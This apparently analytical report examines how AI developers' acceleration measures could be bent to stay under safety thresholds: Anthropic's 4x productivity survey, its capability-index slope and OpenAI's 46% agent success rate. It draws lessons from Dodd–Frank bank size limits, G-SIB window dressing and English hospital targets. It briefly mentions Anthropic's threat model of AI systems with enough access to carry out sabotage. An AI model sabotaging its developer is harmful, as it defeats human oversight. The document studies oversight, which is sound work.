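Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic didn't publish the question or explain what it meant by productivity. On one reading of the 4x figure, the company would be equally happy if all its technical staff lost their AI tools but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's low-confidence guess for this measure is about 1.55x. On another reading, staff would need four times as long to do last week's work without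 AI.

These readings can give very different numbers, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to do in a 40-hour week what would have taken 160 hours without it. If 120 of those 160 hours were extra work worth only a tenth as much as usual, the week's output is worth 52 ordinary hours. The researcher could truthfully report a fourfold gain, although the value of the work rose only 1.3-fold. Similarly, METR (2026) suggests that AI may greatly speed up low-stakes code at Anthropic that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

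METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long tasks in 5,305 transcripts would have taken without AI. For seven METR technical staff, the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but the author thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

The type of average also affects the result. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the Redwood essay quotes Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 people about Opus 4.6, in which estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%. Those two extremes, 1.3-fold and 8-fold, have an arithmetic mean of about 4.7 and a geometric mean of about 3.2.

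Redwood also disputes what a genuine fourfold gain would imply. In its rough model, the speed of AI research is

(labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour is four times as fast and compute is unchanged, research is 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to this research and one-third to larger training runs, which would not speed up. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

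The exponent for labour is very uncertain. Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. The same fourfold answer could therefore put the company well below its threshold or slightly above it. Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times what it observed, while Redwood's central estimate is 5.3-fold.

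A developer can change its survey result, without making its product worse, by changing the question, the way it averages the answers, or the formula that converts productivity into progress. Redwood wants Anthropic to publish the details of its survey and its model of progress, or to let a third party review the model privately. It would also prefer that outsiders run the surveys, using the same method at every company. That would standardize the question and the averaging, but somebody would still have to choose the formula.

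### OpenAI's 46%

Measures of agents' success on real research tasks should depend less on opinion. In November 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up to its September report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

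These increases are large, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. In its figures for August to mid-October, agents succeeded on their own at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of writing code to run and serve models. If a lab's tasks were 20% monitoring and 80% serving code, the combined success rate would be about 36%. If the mix changed to 60% monitoring and 40% serving code, the rate would rise to about 57%, even though the agents were no better at either job. The use of agents for monitoring did grow notably between January and August.

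The success rate could also fall as agents improve, because researchers may trust them with harder problems. Grouping tasks by length partly corrects for this, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, and the lengths are estimates.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge each task and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. If the November figures also exclude them, and a fifth of tasks were uncertain, the 46% success rate would fall to 37% if every uncertain task were counted as a failure and rise to 57% if every one were counted as a success. The September success rates also included tasks in which a person had stepped in, as happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only unaided successes, and would fall if OpenAI began to count a brief clarification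 as an intervention.

A lab could change these definitions with very little disruption, whereas changing what researchers delegate would deprive them of useful help. Outsiders could check the figure by applying one definition to a random sample of transcripts from both months, or by giving each new model the same private set of tasks. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison but apparently applied the new method to both months, so the switch probably didn't cause the doubling.

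In the November report, researchers also said what they would sacrifice to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. The 40% is close to Clymer and colleagues' first threshold of half the staff, but the question was hypothetical and people may not like to call their colleagues dispensable. A 50% threshold on this survey would be clear, but a company could stay under it by surveying managers instead of researchers, if managers valued headcount more.

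### Why a capability index can bend

A capability index doesn't depend on staff opinions, and its level is fairly hard to fake, as Kaplan argues. But detecting acceleration requires measuring the index's slope over time, which depends on more choices than the level does.

The index begins with a table of models and benchmarks, with many gaps. The usual statistical model predicts a score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

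Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Easy benchmarks give little information about strong models. Suppose a is 0.1 and two models have capabilities of 150 and 160. They should score 50% and 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 150, but 98.2% and 99.3% on one of difficulty 110, where a few wrongly marked questions could hide the difference. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index had a difficulty below Mythos Preview's capability, which made the model's score uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

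Developers therefore have a good reason to keep adding harder benchmarks, but new benchmarks can change the index's slope. The index gives each model a single capability score, while models may improve quickly at coding and slowly at scientific judgement. Adding coding tests would then make recent progress look faster, and adding judgement tests would make it look slower. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty and says a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

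To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of models that advanced its frontier and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. A threshold of 2 would have been met at some breakpoints but not others. A developer could choose a favourable breakpoint without making its product worse, so the slope is much easier to manage than the level of the scores. Fixing the benchmarks and the method for choosing the break in advance would remove most of this freedom.

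A more basic objection is that the scale has no natural unit. Nobody can show that a rise from 140 to 150 is as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160. Suppose models score 130, 140, 150 and 160 in successive years. Progress looks steady. On another scale, where every 10 points becomes a doubling, they score 1, 2, 4 and 8, and progress appears to double in speed each year. Both scales rank the models identically and, with a suitably adjusted curve, predict the same test results. Stretching one part of the scale would change the slope ratio, although halving every score would not.

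A regulator could still adopt one scale by convention and respond when the slope on that scale doubles. That would give a clear rule, but it would not show that AI research itself was going twice as fast or why the slope had changed.

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that AI had not helped significantly. The company calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, though it gave external reviewers more detail. It also argued that if AI had caused the bend, earlier models would be responsible, not Mythos Preview. Redwood considers this backwards, because if weaker models had produced a large acceleration, a stronger model should produce a larger one.

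### The developers' own thresholds

The three companies' frameworks define the danger in different ways. Chan and colleagues gave these definitions in March 2026:

- Anthropic's threshold concerned compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.
- OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement covered a model as useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their situation in 2024.
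- Google DeepMind recommended high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy set out two ways to cross the threshold. Either a model becomes able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the automation of AI research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

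The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds are less exact than they sound, because their definitions describe what a model would do for a lab but don't specify a test that an outsider could run. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. Nobody has published a way to convert that ability, or a 46% success rate, into an equivalent amount of help from a mid-career engineer.

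Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer changing its tests as its models approached a threshold. It used to rely on a set of automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests, because a model that failed them probably couldn't accelerate research much. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, passed nearly all of them, and Anthropic said they no longer provided evidence that models were below the threshold. It based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on staff experience and found that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders.

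A survey of 18 people supported that judgement. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as had happened with the previous model, but this time it didn't do so. That was wise, because questioning only the alarming answers is likely to make the result less alarming. Anthropic recognizes a similar bias in how it investigated early reports of major contributions by Mythos Preview. It concentrated on the positive claims, and most of the contributions proved smaller than they first seemed.

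Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold, AI R&D-4, for AI that could automate an entry-level researcher's work. The later policy replaced it with a threat model about AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage. Anthropic believes the new definition would cover several of its past models.

### Justified revision and moving the line

A company changing its tests is weak evidence of gaming, because a test that every new model passes is no longer useful. Comparing the old and new rules on the same model is more informative. If the new rule would have caught everything the old one did, the company has not made its threshold easier to stay under.

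By that standard, Anthropic's replacement of AI R&D-4 doesn't look like an attempt to exempt its models, because more of them meet the new definition. But a definition that covers more models is not stricter if meeting it requires less of the company. Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to decide whether each model needed a particular level of safeguards, while the newer version puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk.

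Replacing the rule-out tests is harder to defend as a neutral change. Anthropic was right to stop treating them as reassurance, but when a model passes a rule-out test, the test has failed to rule out the danger, and a preset trigger would normally lead to closer inspection. Anthropic reported lower confidence than for any earlier model, and METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release. Even so, Anthropic based the final decision on its own internal judgement after the objective tests had stopped supporting the same conclusion.

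Counting only acceleration that AI causes is a reasonable refinement, because otherwise a lab could cross the threshold by hiring more people or buying more chips. But it lets the developer attribute any rise in speed to something other than AI, and the developer also holds the evidence about the cause. Embedded evaluators could make this refinement more credible by conducting the interviews themselves.

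The baseline also needs protection. If a company compared each year with the one before, its progress could become 40% faster every year without the comparison ever showing a doubling, even though after three years progress would be about 2.7 times as fast as at the start. Fixed baselines, such as OpenAI's (2024) and Anthropic's (2018 to 2024), prevent this, and a regulator should be suspicious of a proposal to update them.

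Some procedural rules would make honest revisions easier to recognize. A developer could announce a change to its test method before testing the next model, and publish results under both the old and new methods for at least one model. If the old method would have triggered a response and the new one would not, the developer could carry out the response until an outside evaluator approved the change. These rules would slightly delay a developer with a good reason for the change, and they would make changing the method much less useful as a way to avoid a threshold.

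## What banks and health care providers did under single limits and composite scores

AI developers have not published internal measurements for long enough to show how they would respond to a trigger over several years. Regulators have a longer record of applying single limits and composite scores to banks and health care providers, and economists have studied what happened near the cut-offs.

### A size limit for banks

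The Dodd–Frank Act, the American law passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, ties many of a bank's duties to its total assets. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described the thresholds in force that year. A bank that grew past $10 billion faced examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, caps on the fees it earned from card payments, and annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Heavier Federal Reserve supervision began at $50 billion, and stricter capital and liquidity requirements began at $250 billion.

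According to the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*, a size limit is objective and leaves banks little room to exploit differences between rules, but it creates "cliff" effects because a bank that grows slightly can take on a whole set of duties. Banks could therefore be expected to stay just below the limit. By 2016 bankers had told many stories about doing so, but the New York Fed's economists had seen no systematic evidence of it.

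In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) used an event study, which looks at how share prices move when news arrives, and concluded that investors expected higher net regulatory costs for banks above the thresholds. They also found that American banks a little below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on some of their lending. Bouwman and colleagues think these banks were trying to avoid or delay the costs, or to make sure that any growth was profitable enough to justify them. The study's main weakness is that bank sizes weren't randomly assigned, so banks near a threshold may have grown slowly for other reasons.

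*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* tracked banks as they crossed the $10 billion line. After the law appeared, banks grew more slowly as they approached the line, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. This makes sense if much of the compliance cost is fixed. For example, a cost of $20 million a year is 0.2% of assets for a $10 billion bank but only 0.1% for a $20 billion bank, so a bank that has to pay it has a reason to get bigger quickly. The change in the timing of growth after the law makes coincidence less likely, though banks also buy each other for many reasons unrelated to regulation.

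### How economists measure bunching

To measure bunching, an economist sorts banks into narrow bands of size and counts the banks in each. The economist then estimates how many each band would have held without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the bands far from the threshold or by using the distribution from before the law. Suppose the estimates are 10 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and 12 between $10 billion and $12 billion, but the actual counts are 16 and 6. The six extra banks below the threshold match the six missing above it, which suggests that six banks limited their size to stay below $10 billion.

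The gap above the line also gives an estimate of what the rule costs. A bank gives up some profit by staying small, so it will do so only if the rule would cost it more. Suppose the lost profit grows with the square of the distance from the bank's preferred size. If a bank that would prefer to have $11 billion loses $2 million a year by staying at $10 billion, one that would prefer $12 billion loses $8 million. If banks that would prefer up to $12 billion stay at $10 billion and those that would prefer more don't, the rule must cost a bank about $8 million a year.

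In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to American banks. They found that the Dodd–Frank rules imposed substantial costs, but significantly less than banks had reported. Their estimate depends on a model of how banks choose their size, and it will be wrong if something other than regulation distorted the distribution of bank sizes. Even so, the result gives regulators a reason to be sceptical of companies' claims about how much a threshold will hurt them.

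It's debatable whether a bank that stays at $9.8 billion is gaming the rule. It is smaller, and a smaller bank usually does less damage if it fails. But Congress didn't set the limit to stop banks from growing, and a customer who pays more for a loan because the bank wants to stay under $10 billion gets nothing in return. Most of the behaviour in these studies is real restraint that lawmakers may not have wanted.

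### Four smaller steps instead of a cliff

In 2019 American regulators replaced the single large step in rules at $50 billion with four categories of large banks, each adding a smaller set of rules. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) studied 2016 to 2023 in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* and found that the change reduced bunching.

That is the most direct evidence that smaller steps work, but the reform did more than divide one step into four. In 2018 Congress had raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards from $100 billion. A bank with $49 billion therefore had much less reason to avoid growing, however regulators arranged the higher steps. Deposits also surged during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, which pushed some banks to sizes they hadn't planned.

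The new categories also depend on more than size. Under the rules described in the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to change the capital requirements of the largest American banks, a bank with $150 billion in assets would normally be in the lowest of the four categories. It moves up if any one of four other measures reaches $75 billion: cross-border activity, short-term wholesale funding (money borrowed briefly from large investors, who can leave quickly), assets outside its banking business, or commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. To stay in the lowest category, it has to keep all four below that level, as under the any-one-fires rule in the cost model.

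### The score for the biggest banks

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is one whose failure could damage the whole financial system. It has to hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Banking supervisors use a composite score to decide which banks qualify and how much extra capital they need. The score was designed by the Basel Committee, an international group of supervisors.

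The score covers five categories, each with a weight of 20%: size, connections with other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace the bank's services, complexity, and activity across borders. Twelve indicators make up the categories. For each one, the supervisor divides the bank's amount by the total for the world's large banks:

score = 10,000 × the sum of (weight × bank's amount ÷ world total)

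An American bank is a G-SIB if it scores at least 130. Its surcharge is 1% of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk) for a score of 130 to 229, 1.5% for 230 to 329, and so on. American regulators also calculate a second score, which uses short-term wholesale funding in place of the services category, and apply whichever surcharge is higher.

Choosing a cut-off is still hard with a composite score. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) points out that the scores show no clear and indisputable level at which a bank becomes systemically important.

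The bands also create cliffs. Suppose a bank scores 232 on the first score, which determines its surcharge, and has 8% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives (contracts that banks trade directly with each other and with clients). That indicator has a weight of about 6.7%, so it contributes about 53 points. If the bank cuts its derivatives by a tenth and leaves the other eleven indicators unchanged, its score falls by about 5 points, to 227, and its surcharge falls from 1.5% to 1%. With risk-weighted assets of $500 billion, the bank needs $2.5 billion less capital.

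### Shrinking for the last day of the year

Under the current American rules, the derivatives indicator counts only what a bank holds on December 31. So a bank can cut its derivatives in late December and rebuild them in January, a practice called window dressing.

*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their surcharges. The reductions were larger among banks that had more to gain or could adjust their balance sheets more easily. These differences are better evidence that banks were responding to the surcharge than the year-end fall alone, because many banks do less business around the holidays whatever the rules are. But banks with more to gain may also have different clients and markets, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the rule's effect.

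In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik used supervisory data on a large sample of European Union banks to approximate each bank's score every quarter and compare G-SIBs with other banks. The G-SIBs' scores moved quite differently from the others' at year-end, and some of the banks shrank enough to affect how supervisors assessed them. Tight capital requirements seemed to be an important reason. The main limitation is that the researchers had only four observations a year. Banks may also trim their figures at the end of March, June and September because of other rules, in which case the comparison would understate the window dressing.

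Later research for the Basel Committee attributed around half of the observed year-end contractions to window dressing by G-SIBs, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The other half presumably includes the ordinary slowdown in business, so an official who treated every year-end contraction as gaming would be wrong about half the time.

As the cost model predicts, banks seem to start with the components that are easiest to adjust. The adjustments were especially large in derivatives, and an American study cited by the Federal Reserve found that G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did. Banks can sell or cancel many derivatives positions quickly, which is harder to do with assets that trade so rarely that their price is uncertain.

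Window dressing also affects banks that don't do it. Naylor (2024) explains that because the score measures each bank against all the others, a few banks can change everyone's requirements. Suppose an honest bank holds 8 of the world's 100 units of something the score counts. If the other banks cut their 92 units by 5% for the reporting date, the total falls to 95.4 and the honest bank's share rises from 8% to about 8.4%, raising its contribution to the score by nearly 5%. A relative threshold for AI, such as one set at a tenth of the largest training run, would have a similar weakness if the leading company understated its run.

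The second American score avoids this by using fixed coefficients instead of world totals, but the coefficients have become outdated. The Federal Reserve proposes to divide most of them by 1.2 to reflect changes in the economy and the financial system, and to adjust them every year for economic growth and inflation.

The weights have also strayed from what regulators intended. Short-term wholesale funding was supposed to provide about 20% of the second score, but because regulators had little data when they set the coefficient, it has provided about 30% ever since. Its formula has a further flaw:

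funding score = 350 × short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank with $300 billion of this funding and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 105. If its risk-weighted assets grow to $1,200 billion and its funding stays the same, its score drops to 87.5, so the bank appears less dangerous even though it has taken on more risk. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a regulator who watched only the total score might not notice.

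### Averages and smaller steps

The usual remedy for window dressing is to measure more often. The European Central Bank's bulletin, ECB (2023), suggested averaging data collected more often, so that a bank's surcharge would reflect its risk throughout the year. The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal does this for American G-SIBs, with a frequency that depends on the component.

| Component | How banks report it now | Proposed method |
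|---|---|---|
| Derivatives, securities held for trading or available for sale, claims on and debts to other financial firms | Value on December 31 | Mostly daily averages |
| Securities outstanding, assets held for clients, hard-to-value assets, cross-border claims and debts | Value on December 31 | Average of month-end values |
| Total exposures | Average over the fourth quarter | Average of quarterly figures over the year |
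| Payments and underwriting | Total for the year | Total for the year |

Suppose a bank has 100 units of derivatives all year and cuts them to 80 for the last five business days. Its measured amount is 80 under the current rule, but would be 99.6 if averaged over 250 business days. To bring that average down to 80, the bank would have to make a real cut and hold 80 units all year.

Averages of month-end values protect less than daily averages. If the bank cut its holdings to 80 for one day at the end of each month, every reading would be 80, but its true average for the year would be about 99. It would have to do this 12 times, which would cost some money and increase the risk of discovery. The Federal Reserve accepts this weakness mainly for components that are hard to adjust or expensive to calculate daily, which seems a sensible division.

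Banks below the G-SIB line would still report quarter-end values, and those large enough to need a score would calculate it from the average of the year's four readings. The Federal Reserve argues that these banks have less reason to manage their figures, because the score doesn't set their capital requirements. That may be true of most, but a bank with a score of 128 has a strong reason to stay below 130.

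The Federal Reserve also wants to remove the cliffs. It has noticed that banks' scores on the second measure, which is a composite, tend to bunch near the top of a band, especially at year-end. Its proposal would narrow each band from 100 points to 20 and reduce the surcharge each band adds from half a percentage point to a tenth of a percentage point.

If a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets trimmed its score from 732 to 727, its surcharge would currently fall from 4% to 3.5%, reducing its required capital by $5 billion. Under the proposal, the surcharge would fall from 3.8% to 3.7%, a reduction of $1 billion. However, the proposal has five times as many thresholds. If a bank's score is equally likely to be anywhere in a band, a five-point cut takes it below a threshold 5% of the time now and would do so 25% of the time under the proposal. The average saving is 0.025 percentage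 points in both cases. Smaller steps remove the large saving for banks just above a threshold, but all banks still have some reason to trim their scores, so the proposal also needs the averages.

These reforms are close to taking effect, but not all are final. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on October 16, along with a consultation on the whole method. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected to complete the G-SIB surcharge rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that she expects a vote on the wider package of capital rules by the end of the year. There is no evidence yet on how banks will respond to either reform.

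The bank evidence doesn't show that composites are easier to game than single limits. Banks near the size thresholds mostly changed how fast they grew, whereas G-SIBs made temporary adjustments. But those adjustments were unusually easy because many components of the G-SIB score were measured on a single day. A size limit based on one day's assets would invite the same behaviour.

### England's four-hour target

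From 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. The target produced clear bunching, with departures spiking in the last few minutes before four hours and then dropping steeply.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, reviewed official statistics, audits and surveys to see how the health service had responded to this target and others. They cite the National Audit Office's finding that the share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using the service. They also report that hospitals gamed the target. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which officials measured performance. Others left patients waiting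 in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, because waiting time was counted only from when patients entered the department.

Other targets had similar problems. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result. This was substitution, and the hospital's figures could still have been accurate because the target did not cover follow-up appointments.

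Bevan and Hood conclude that performance really improved, but that nobody could say how much of the reported progress was genuine because the government had no systematic way to audit the figures. Their evidence comes from many separate inquiries, so it is a better guide to the kinds of gaming that occurred than to how common they were.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied what happened to the patients, using records of millions of emergency visits in England from 2011 to 2013. They estimated how the lengths of all stays would have been distributed without the target, based on stays too short or too long for it to matter much. They then compared the treatment and survival of patients near the four-hour mark with what they would have expected for similar patients.

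Among the patients it affected, the target cut time in the emergency department by about 20 minutes and mortality by 14%. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients to hospital, some of whom probably didn't need it. The researchers compared patients of different severity and departments with different levels of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had probably saved lives.

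The spike just before four hours may therefore partly reflect faster treatment. If a doctor hurries to treat a patient who would otherwise have left at 4 hours 20 minutes, and the patient leaves at 3 hours 55 minutes, the graph looks the same as if a clerk had written down the wrong time. Distinguishing the two requires data on patients' health.

An important weakness of the result is that the target applied to every hospital in England, so the researchers had no comparison group and had to infer what would have happened without the target from the shape of the distribution. If the target also changed the care of patients who stayed for one hour or ten, their estimate would be inaccurate. The estimate also can't measure harm to people outside the emergency department, such as patients who had operations cancelled.

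### Nursing-home stars

Since 2008, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, has given each American nursing home a composite score of one to five stars. The score combines health inspection results, the number of staff per resident, and quality measures such as how many residents fall or develop bedsores.

In its early years, the combining rule started with the stars a home earned from inspectors and adjusted them, rather than averaging the ratings. A home gained one star if its staffing rating was at least four stars and higher than its inspection rating, and another if its quality rating was five stars. It lost a star for a one-star rating on either. A home with one star from inspectors could gain only one more. The rule therefore put the component that was hardest to fake first and limited how far the others could move the total. But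 the limits were loose enough that a home with three stars from inspectors could end up anywhere from one to five, depending on figures it reported itself.

*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) studied more than a thousand nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. The researchers found that homes whose ratings rose also tended to become more profitable, which gave them a motive to inflate their figures. Better ratings did not always reflect better care. The researchers used a statistical model to compare what homes reported with other signs of quality, and identified roughly 6% to 8.5% of the homes as likely inflators. The study covers only one state. The model may have flagged some honest homes, since nobody caught the flagged homes falsifying a report, and it may have missed homes that inflated their figures more carefully.

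Staffing was one of the easiest components to manage. Homes used to report their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection. Inspections came about once a year, so a home that expected one soon could bring in extra people, just as banks could prepare for the December 31 measurement. In April 2018, the agency began to calculate staffing ratings from daily payroll records, which homes had been submitting since 2016.

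Rau (2018), in an analysis for Kaiser Health News, found that about seven in ten nursing homes had fewer staff in the payroll data than in their earlier reports, and that average staffing was about 12% lower. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) studied payroll data from more than 15,000 homes and found that staffing varied widely from day to day, with registered nurses' hours about 40% lower at weekends. As with China's automatic pollution monitors, cheating doesn't explain the whole difference between the earlier reports and the payroll data, because the two methods covered different days and counted some hours differently.

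A home can still falsify its payroll records, but that is much harder than exaggerating on a form, because an auditor can check the records against what employees receive and what the home tells the tax authorities.

The agency still took many of its quality measures from the homes' own assessments of their residents. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) compared these assessments with Medicare's hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 and found that homes had reported fewer than three in five of the falls that caused a major injury. Some homes probably hid falls and others were careless. Either way, the composite overstated their safety, and better staffing data would not have corrected it.

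### What carries over to AI

Averages would help with anything a lab does every day. If a regulator checked how many chips a lab's AI research agents were using only on December 31, the lab could pause them that day. Averaging daily computing logs would make that pointless. But averaging can't do much for a measurement that a lab makes once, such as the pretraining loss of a finished model. Requiring the lab to report every large training run would stop it from choosing which one to present, but wouldn't prevent window dressing.

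Payroll records have several counterparts in AI. A cloud provider's invoices, a lab's job-scheduling logs and its staff payroll all exist for other reasons, and the lab would have trouble running its business if they were wrong. They are better evidence of how much a lab relies on AI than a questionnaire is, although none of them directly measures the speed of research. Together, these records could show that a lab had stopped hiring researchers while its research compute tripled, but not whether AI agents had made the discoveries.

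Smaller steps suit duties that can be increased gradually. A regulator could ask for a quarterly report at one level, an outside evaluator at the next, and monthly inspections above that. A halt in training is harder to divide into small steps, though a longer wait before using a new model internally might work instead. Some banks grew faster after crossing $10 billion. Similarly, if an AI rule imposes a large fixed cost at a single threshold, a lab that decides to cross it may do so by a wide margin to make the cost worthwhile.

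The statistical methods transfer less well because there are so few leading AI developers. There are only eight American G-SIBs, but researchers could compare them with foreign G-SIBs and with many ordinary banks over many quarters. Suppose eight banks each report for ten years, and year-end is the lowest quarter in 40 of the 80 cases. If every quarter were equally likely to be lowest and the cases were independent, the probability of at least 40 would be about one in a million. With four AI labs and two years, the same proportion would be 4 of 8 cases, and the probability of at least 4 would be about 11%. There may also be no good comparison group, since a small developer's research could differ from a leading lab's in almost every respect.

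Regulators in these fields also had many years to find and fix the problems. The Federal Reserve adopted its G-SIB surcharge in 2015. Its current proposal to use averages for most of the year-end indicators came 11 years later, after an earlier attempt in 2023. Nursing homes' staffing ratings relied on the old reports for about ten years. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months, the slower of the two estimates for AI, a developer could do as much with one operation after 11 years as with about 300 at the start. By the time regulators learned how labs gamed a compute threshold, the same amount of compute would accomplish far more than when they set the threshold.

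Gruber and colleagues could also check whether the four-hour target had helped patients, because hospitals record deaths. An acceleration threshold is meant to prevent harm that may be rare, delayed or unprecedented. If several labs stopped just below the threshold, a regulator would have no measure comparable to a death rate for checking whether this had made anyone safer.
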